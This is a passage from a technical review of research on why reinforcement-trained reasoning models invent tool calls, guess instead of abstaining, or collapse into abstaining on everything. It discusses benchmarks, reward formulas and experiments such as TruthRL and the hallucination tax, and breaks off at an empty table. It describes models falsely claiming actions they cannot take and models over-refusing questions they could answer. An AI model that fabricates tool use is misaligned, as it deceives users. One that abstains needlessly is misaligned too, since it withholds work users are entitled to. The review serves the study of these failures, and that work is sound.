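Yin and colleagues also tested whether the ReCall-trained model invents tools because it has become worse at following instructions in general. Its score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, which tests basic compliance with instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request. Its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5 on the base part of the multi-turn section of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool use over several exchanges.

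A general decline in instruction following is unlikely to explain a 55-point rise in hallucination, because losses of one to three points are too small. The BFCL result also shows that the model's skill with tools carried over to tools outside its training data. A developer who looked only at these three benchmarks would conclude that training had gone well and miss the increase in invented tools.

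The checks cover only the model trained with ReCall, so the maths-trained model could still have lost some ability to follow instructions. BFCL's base subset contains only tasks that the model can complete with its tools. The checks omit a separate multi-turn subset in which a function the model needs is missing, which would have been a useful second test of the main finding.

### Changes inside the model

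To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, before and after GRPO on GSM8K. They used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher gives both versions of the model the same $m$ inputs and records one layer's activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input. The products $K = XX^T$ and $L = YY^T$ record how similar each input's activations are to those of every other input. CKA compares the two patterns of similarity:

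$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two such patterns are related. A CKA of 1 means that inputs with similar activations before training still have similar activations afterwards, while a CKA of 0 means that the pattern after training is unrelated to the one before.

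CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from SimpleToolHalluBench. The first version of the paper calls this a collapse of the representations related to tool reliability, and Ravikumar presents the collapse as the mechanism behind the hallucinations. The published version uses the more cautious term "substantial drift".

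CKA can show that training changed how the model processes tool requests more than how it processes mathematics, but not that this change caused the hallucinations or affected anything specific to reliability. The model's processing of requests about history or translation might have changed just as much, since they too lie outside the training data. Comparisons with those requests, and with tool requests that the model could fulfil, would help test whether the change is specific to reliability.

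A second analysis makes it less convincing that uneven drift in representations explains hallucination. After ReCall training on SynTool, CKA in the early layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88, and it followed nearly the same path for tool tasks and mathematics. The uneven drift was therefore largely absent from this model, even though it hallucinated the most, on 90.2% of no-tool requests and every distractor request. The tool tasks in this analysis came from SynTool, so the CKA values aren't directly comparable with those from SimpleToolHalluBench.

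Yin and colleagues also trained linear probes to find where in the network correct and hallucinated responses differ. These simple classifiers predict from a component's activations whether the response is correct or hallucinated. The probes scored highest on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Scores there exceeded 0.14 from layer 20 onwards, compared with averages of 0.06 for attention outputs and 0.07 for multilayer perceptron outputs.

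These scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines them as the share of responses that the classifier labels correctly, but random guessing would get about half right, so 0.14 can't be plain accuracy. If it means accuracy above chance, the best probes were right roughly 64% of the time, which is a weak signal. Even an excellent probe would show only that activations differ when responses differ. To establish a cause, researchers would have to alter those activations and see whether the model hallucinated less.

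### Abstention on questions without tools

Independent evidence comes from questions that involve no tools. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted necessary information from existing benchmark problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

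Reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without reasoning training, but only two pairs were compared. One pair was Llama 3.3 70B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other was Qwen 2.5 32B and s1.1, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason. Each reasoning model was trained from the instruction-tuned model it was compared with, so these pairs are better matched than Yin and colleagues' distilled models, and the models are several times larger. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where s1.1 had become more accurate on solvable problems.

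*Tulu 3* released a copy of its model after each training stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how abstention changed from one stage to the next. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO tended to improve abstention, except on questions with missing context, where fine-tuning sharply reduced it. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and instruction following, made abstention worse. The pattern was similar in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. This result closely parallels the GSM8K experiment, though it comes from a different model, algorithm (PPO) and test.

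Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention either. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its abstention didn't improve on one dataset of incomplete problems and got worse on another. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, so the trend may not apply to every reasoning model.

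The models often wrote about their uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If the same is true when a tool is missing, training preserves the information the model needs to abstain but teaches it not to use that information. This would be easier to correct than a collapse of the relevant representations.

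The automatic judge is a weakness of AbstentionBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified responses as abstentions or not, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The annotated responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If reasoning models express doubt differently, the judge may miss it more often. This seems unlikely to explain all of the 24% drop, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

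### Thinking in other tests

Several later studies compare models with thinking on and off, and most find little benefit for reliability. *ToolSearcher* (2026) measured how well three Qwen models choose tools from a large collection, using F1, a score that falls when a model misses a suitable tool or chooses an unsuitable one. With thinking on, overall F1 fell from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B, from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, although scores improved in some individual scenarios. This supports only part of what Yin and colleagues found, because choosing badly from a collection is a different mistake from inventing a tool.

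*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings. Prompting them to think improved abstention slightly in a 2-billion-parameter model but worsened it in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions, while writing at least as much reasoning as on the answerable ones.

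Thinking can also lead a model to skip tools it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that hands out work to tools and other models. With thinking on, it sometimes attempted a calculation itself and got it wrong, whereas with thinking off it had correctly used a code tool. In another case, it told the user that an online document was inaccessible without searching for it. The document was available, so this was over-abstention.

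Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning models abstain more, if the reward encourages it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, which became better at handling unanswerable questions and matched or beat some much larger models. The results from ReCall and GSM8K therefore apply to rewards for completing tasks and may not hold under other rewards.

### Missing tools in commercial models

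The effect of reasoning training is less clear in commercial models, because their developers combine many kinds of training. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes a debate over whether this holds for models that have gone through a complete training pipeline.

The closest public counterpart to SimpleToolHalluBench is Anthropic's test for what it calls input hallucinations, reported in the system card (the developer's published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of that section, describes 500 prompts for tasks such as running code, reading files or querying a database, all of which need tools the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, and Anthropic later reported 89.5% for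 Claude Opus 4.7.

Capable models clearly don't have to invent tools most of the time. But the rates alone don't show what effect reasoning training had. It might have raised hallucination while another part of training lowered it by more. Anthropic would have to publish results for the same model before and after reasoning training to settle this.

A model that scores 89.5% still fails on about one in ten of these prompts. That rate can't be compared directly with the 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, because Yin and colleagues used different prompts and scoring. Anthropic also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this refers to hallucination in general, not just missing tools.

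Thinking still has mixed effects in some large commercial models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with thinking on and off. On questions that a model could answer by reading its context carefully, thinking reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions about what would happen next, it raised the hallucination rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The suggested explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. The questions didn't involve missing tools, but the results show that extra reasoning can reduce one kind of error while increasing another, even in models far larger than those in the training experiments.

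Abstention also varies widely among the latest models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, though every model should then have abstained much more often. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Astra abstained nearly as often with a right answer available as without one, so its high abstention rate mostly reflects general caution.

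## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess

Yin and colleagues found that a model invented tools more often after training only on school mathematics. The reward might explain this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so training favours guessing. The habit might then carry over to tool calls when the model can't fulfil a request, but experiments so far haven't settled whether it does.

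### The argument step by step

Suppose a training method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering gets an average reward of $p$, while abstaining gets 0. Training that favors higher average reward therefore pushes the model to answer whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

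The training algorithm encourages guessing even if the model never calculates these odds. In the earlier GRPO example, the two right answers each had an advantage of +1.73, while the five wrong answers and the abstention each had −0.58. The average advantage of the seven attempts that gave an answer is +0.08. The update therefore makes abstaining less likely and answering slightly more likely overall, even though it makes each wrong answer less likely.

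Even rare successes affect training. If a model is right 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all of them are the same. Each of the 15 failures gets only −0.26.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever information the model has about which answer the grader will accept. But the proof assumes that some response other than an abstention is correct, which isn't true when a user asks for a bank transfer and the model has no tool for making one. Falsely claiming to have made the transfer and honestly saying "I can't do that" both score zero, so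 the reward favours neither.

### When answering pays

A developer can change the balance by penalizing wrong answers, rewarding abstentions, or both. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer earn $-L$ and an abstention earn $r$. Answering pays when its average reward is higher than $r$:

$$p - (1-p)L > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r+L}{1+L}$$

The table applies this rule to a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right.

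| Penalty for a wrong answer ($L$) | Reward for abstaining ($r$) | Answering pays above | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.2 | Abstain |

The break-even point depends only on the relative sizes of the differences between the three rewards. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward in the last row and then doubling the results gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer, and the break-even point is still 75%. For the same reason, the binary reward of +1 and −1 described earlier has a break-even point of zero, even though it penalizes wrong answers.

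Ravikumar traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input. A model can follow the rule only if its confidence is informative.

### How benchmarks may preserve guessing

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, divide the problem into two parts: why text prediction produces false statements, and why later training doesn't remove them. For the first part, they compare writing valid statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are real and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can sort them by labelling a statement valid if it assigns that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

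$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If a birthday never appears in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Sorting valid statements from erroneous ones is then little better than chance, so when a calibrated model gives a date for such a birthday, it is nearly always wrong.

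This extends Kalai and Vempala's 2024 proof to models that respond to prompts and whose training data includes "I don't know". As with the earlier proof, a model can avoid the bound by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also makes this point.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to benchmarks. They examined ten from popular leaderboards, and nine scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair response containing factual errors could get 5 or 6.

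In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how ranking models by accuracy can mislead. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without instructions about guessing and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
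|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. Its share of right answers rises by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, which suggests that only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it gave up lucky guesses, not because it knew less.

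Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings influence training because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but neither paper measures how strong the influence is. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist it, since the model abstained on most of these questions and scored lower on accuracy as a result.

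### Stating the penalty in the question

The 2025 paper proposes adding an explicit confidence target to existing benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's chance of being right is above some value $t$. A wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, and an abstention would score zero. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A model that abstains appropriately at every target has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across the targets, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

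The 2026 paper calls this kind of test an open rubric and examines whether such a test would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and otherwise abstains. The table shows how the method changed four models' SimpleQA scores, first on accuracy and then on right answers minus wrong answers.

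| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Right minus wrong, no rule stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

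The method lowers every model's score on the ordinary accuracy test, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raises every score. Where the instructions say to guess, however, the model never abstains and picks the better of its two answers, so the small gains there come from having a second try. The method also does better when points are subtracted for wrong answers but the question doesn't say so. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the method attractive, and stating the penalty in the question mainly makes the test fairer to the models.

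The models responded to the stated penalty. Without the two-answer method, Grok 4's score for right minus wrong answers rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule. But the models adjusted too little, because a model can follow an instruction to be cautious and still overestimate how often it is right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

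### The hallucination tax

A training reward changes a model directly, whereas a benchmark affects it only through its developers' choices. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the reward's direct effect. The "hallucination tax" is that models become less likely to abstain from answering when they are trained with reinforcement learning on solvable problems.

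To test for it, they needed mathematics problems that look solvable but aren't. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them in one of five ways:

- deleting essential information
- making essential information ambiguous
- adding unrealistic conditions
- asking about something that the problem never mentions
- removing the question itself

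The model could choose whichever change suited a problem, or leave the problem unchanged. In one rewritten problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, but the problem no longer gives enough information. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

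Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 rewritten problems and judged about 87% of those rewritten by o3-mini to be properly unanswerable. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So some of the training problems labelled unanswerable probably had answers.

Shi and colleagues then trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO and a binary reward. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training on solvable problems alone, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. They report that abstention can fall by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, or by 73%. These relative falls are large partly because the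 models rarely abstained before training, when their average rates were between 0% and about 20%.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and give a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. The table compares models trained with and without this change. SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are. The last column shows average accuracy over five sets of solvable math problems, with each set weighted equally.

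| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Abstention on new rewritten problems | Mean accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

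The three larger models abstained far more often but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The largest losses, 7 to 10 points for the Qwen models, were on a set of only 40 competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics, but it learned to abstain when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%.

This remedy changes the training data while keeping the reward binary, and the same kind of arithmetic shows what it teaches. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can tell about it, and let $p$ be the chance that the model would solve it if it did have an answer. Answering earns $(1-q)p$ on average and abstaining earns $q$, so answering pays when

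$$p > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, $q$ is the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. With 10% unanswerable problems, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ is above 11%. With 30%, the threshold rises to 43%, and with 50%, the expected reward for answering is never higher than for abstaining. This may explain why accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama when half the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because it was better at telling the problems apart.

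The reward also gives a model no credit for saying that it can't solve a problem that has an answer. The reward teaches the model to recognize faulty problems, which is only one part of knowing when to abstain.

The results on SelfAware are hard to interpret for a different reason, because the tests include no answerable factual questions. A model that abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on many it could answer, and these tests wouldn't detect it. This limits what the results can show about whether the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Shi and colleagues take them as evidence that the models did, because the training included only mathematics.

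### From mathematics to invented tools

The hallucination tax supports part of the explanation for invented tools, because it shows that a habit of answering or abstaining can carry over from mathematics to a different kind of question. Training on mathematics made models less likely to abstain on factual questions, and adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training made them far more likely to abstain.

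The explanation depends on that carry-over. The reward can't favour inventing a call over abstaining when the right tool is missing, and the mathematics training didn't include requests with missing tools anyway. The model would have to learn from solvable problems to always produce something, then keep doing so when it can only invent a call.

Ravikumar argues that when training never rewards abstention, it selects against declining across everything the model trains on. On his account, the model learns from GSM8K's mathematics problems to always produce a number, and this policy generalizes to requests it should decline. If he is right, any reinforcement learning with such a reward should produce this effect, even without written reasoning.

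When Yin and colleagues trained a model without written reasoning, the same reward raised hallucination only moderately, which is evidence against the simplest version of this view. But that model also learned much less, so it may have undergone less selection. The experiment also used tool tasks, so it doesn't show what reasoning contributes when a model trains only on mathematics.

Both explanations could be partly right. On solvable problems, successful reasoning always ends in an answer, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Training may therefore strengthen chains of thought that fill gaps and continue to an answer. The reward would then determine the direction of the change, and written reasoning would make it larger.

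Researchers could separate these possibilities by training four copies of one model on mathematics alone. Two copies would write out their reasoning and two would answer directly. Within each pair, one copy would train only on solvable problems, while the other would also get unanswerable problems and a reward for abstaining on them. They would then compare the copies at equal accuracy, both on requests with missing tools and on requests the copies could fulfil.

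| Explanation | Where tool hallucination should rise |
|---|---|
| Training selects against declining | Both copies trained only on solvable problems |
| Written reasoning encourages invention | Both copies that write out their reasoning |
| The effect needs both | Only the copy that writes out its reasoning and trains only on solvable problems |

A 7-billion-parameter model that answers directly may learn little mathematics, which would limit the comparison to small gains in accuracy. Half of the experiment would be easier because Shi and colleagues have already trained models on mathematics with and without unanswerable problems, and the models' accuracy differs by only a few points. Testing those models on requests with missing tools would show whether rewarding abstention in mathematics also reduces invented tool calls.

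### Objections to changing benchmarks

If rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, changing how benchmarks score abstentions seems an obvious remedy. Ravikumar proposes scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy. He also proposes that benchmarks include tasks where abstaining is the right response, and report how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

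One objection is that developers have already made models abstain more without any such reform. Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has helped, but he maintains that it can't close the gap on its own. He would drop this claim if training alone brought errors below 10% on tasks made impossible by something missing from the environment. The evidence on this is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking on kept its errors below 10% when it had no tools, but not when it had an irrelevant one.

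Also, no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, and the choice can decide how models rank. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. With a penalty of 1, GPT-4o dropped from second place on accuracy to sixth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it had answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 75%. A system that always abstained would have beaten all eight models at either penalty. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, which is more informative but gives no single winner.

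Open rubrics, which state the scoring penalties in the prompt, avoid arguments about hidden penalties. But they test an unusual situation, since Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't, so a good score might be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

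Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained also works poorly outside short questions. A long report can mix sound claims, hedged guesses and errors, and an agent may make dozens of tool calls before anyone can judge the outcome. Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with discrete answers and treats longer tasks as an open problem. Even for short questions, the scoring depends on a correct answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A model that abstains on a faulty question can score lower than one that repeats the key's mistake.

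Benchmark reform mainly affects which finished models people choose. As Ravikumar notes, it changes the training signal only where the benchmark is also used as training data. A developer who runs GRPO on mathematics problems with a binary reward still gives "I don't know" a score of zero, however leaderboards score it.

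## Rewards that give credit for abstaining

A developer can stop GRPO from treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer by giving abstentions their own reward. On factual questions, this has cut wrong answers by more than half, but the models also gave fewer right answers than models trained with a binary reward. In some runs the model learned to abstain on nearly everything, a failure called abstention collapse. Newer methods lose less accuracy, but their developers haven't shown that these methods beat adding a confidence threshold to a model trained for accuracy.

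### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, is ordinary GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In the tests with retrieval, the prompt included documents found by a search. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets, with abstention rates calculated from the other two columns.

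| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | None (prompted only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieval | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieval | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without retrieval | None (prompted only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without retrieval | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Without retrieval | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

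With retrieval, the TruthRL model gave about 37 fewer answers per 100 questions than the binary model, including about 8 fewer right ones. In effect, about 21% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 52% of the answers the binary model gave, so its abstentions were far from random. It abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no model got right.

The loss of accuracy was larger on questions that need several steps. Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.7 points on CRAG and 5.8 on Natural Questions, but by 10.6 on HotpotQA and 11.1 on MuSiQue. Larger models benefited less. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 28.6% with prompting alone to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

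Wei and colleagues also tried a variant with a separate reward for questions beyond the model's knowledge, which they identified before training with their 256-response test. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response −1. This reduced Llama's wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% when combined with the binary reward. With the three-valued reward, wrong answers barely changed (18.9% against 18.8%) and accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned, but GRPO's reward normalisation offers a simpler explanation.

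### Why abstaining can take over

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. Let $m$ be the amount by which the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. The group's average reward is then $m/4$ above the reward for a wrong answer, and the standard deviation is $m\sqrt{12}/8$. Each abstention gets an advantage of

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{m - m/4}{m\sqrt{12}/8} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

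The margin $m$ cancels out, so the advantage is 1.73 whether abstaining is worth 1 more than a wrong answer or only 0.01 more. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when $m$ is similarly small. In a group of only $n_F$ wrong answers and $n_U$ abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of $\sqrt{n_F/n_U}$. A lone abstention among seven wrong answers gets 2.65, so the push towards abstaining is strongest when the model rarely abstains.

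This explains why Wei and colleagues' variant helped TruthRL so little. If none of 256 responses to a question was correct, a group of attempts at it will probably contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +1 then doesn't change any of the advantages. The variant could help more under the binary reward, because such a group otherwise produced no update.

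Abstaining can also gain when some attempts are correct. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an abstention's advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{n_F - n_T}{G\,s}$$

where $n_T$ is the number of correct answers, $G$ is the group size and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The correct answer gets +2.12, each abstention gets +0.71, and each wrong answer gets −0.71.

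Wei and colleagues describe such groups differently. They call any group with an abstention and at least one correct response "anti-abstention", and say that the reward penalizes abstaining there. Under the formula, it does so only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. They report that abstention fell in these groups during training, but that result is an average, and groups with mostly correct answers could account for it.

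The three-valued reward is meant to produce some abstention, since the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below the break-even point of 50%. But accuracy can still rise during training, so a model that starts abstaining early may never learn to answer questions it could have learned to answer. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, and GRPO gets no signal from that question to reverse the change.

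### Collapse in practice

Gao and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with the three-valued reward. They sorted groups of eight attempts by the outcomes each group contained. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common type had only wrong answers and abstentions. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question.

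Question difficulty may explain why TruthRL's own runs did not collapse with the same batch size. Before training, Llama answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly with retrieval, but on Natural Questions without retrieval it answered only 38.7% correctly and 55.3% incorrectly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with an even larger excess of wrong answers on Natural Questions. After training with the three-valued reward, it abstained on 83.0% of the questions in that dataset, compared with 53.6% for Llama.

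Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how difficult questions can silence a model on easy ones, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They treat the choice to answer as a probability $p = \sigma(v)$, where training adjusts the number $v$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward for answering and abstaining earns 0, plain policy-gradient training changes $v$ in proportion to

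$$p(1-p)\,\big[\bar r - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big]$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and the term with $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty, which should keep the model near its starting point. Questions share the model's parameters, so losses on hard questions can lower $v$ for all of them. If each question had its own $v$, the model would instead learn to answer the easy ones and abstain on the hard ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ weakens both the reward and the KL penalty as $p$ approaches zero. At $p = 0.001$ both are about 250 times weaker than at $p = 0.5$.

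To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They made the model's first token a choice between answering and refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easy held-out questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it still knew nearly all the answers. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

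These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so collapse can happen without GRPO's normalisation. Collapse isn't always permanent. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) likewise notes that over-abstention can be transient or permanent. Few developers would train for thousands of steps hoping for a recovery. Collapse is also hard to detect from the average reward, which rises towards zero as the model stops losing points.

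In Che and colleagues' experiments, the model could refuse only with its first token, whereas most reasoning models can decide to abstain after working on a problem. The live tests used only short factual questions and Qwen2.5 models. The researchers also chose the training mix to meet the conditions for collapse, and they acknowledge that TruthRL's data may not have met those conditions.

The checker can also push a model towards abstaining on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with fixed rules, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but its right answers fell to zero and it abstained on the rest. Fixed rules can reject a right answer because its wording differs from the reference, so answering earns less reward than it should.

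### How large the abstention reward should be

A developer can try to prevent over-abstention by lowering the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to break-even points of 25%, 50% and 75%. The figures for right answers are calculated from the other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
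|---|---|---|---|
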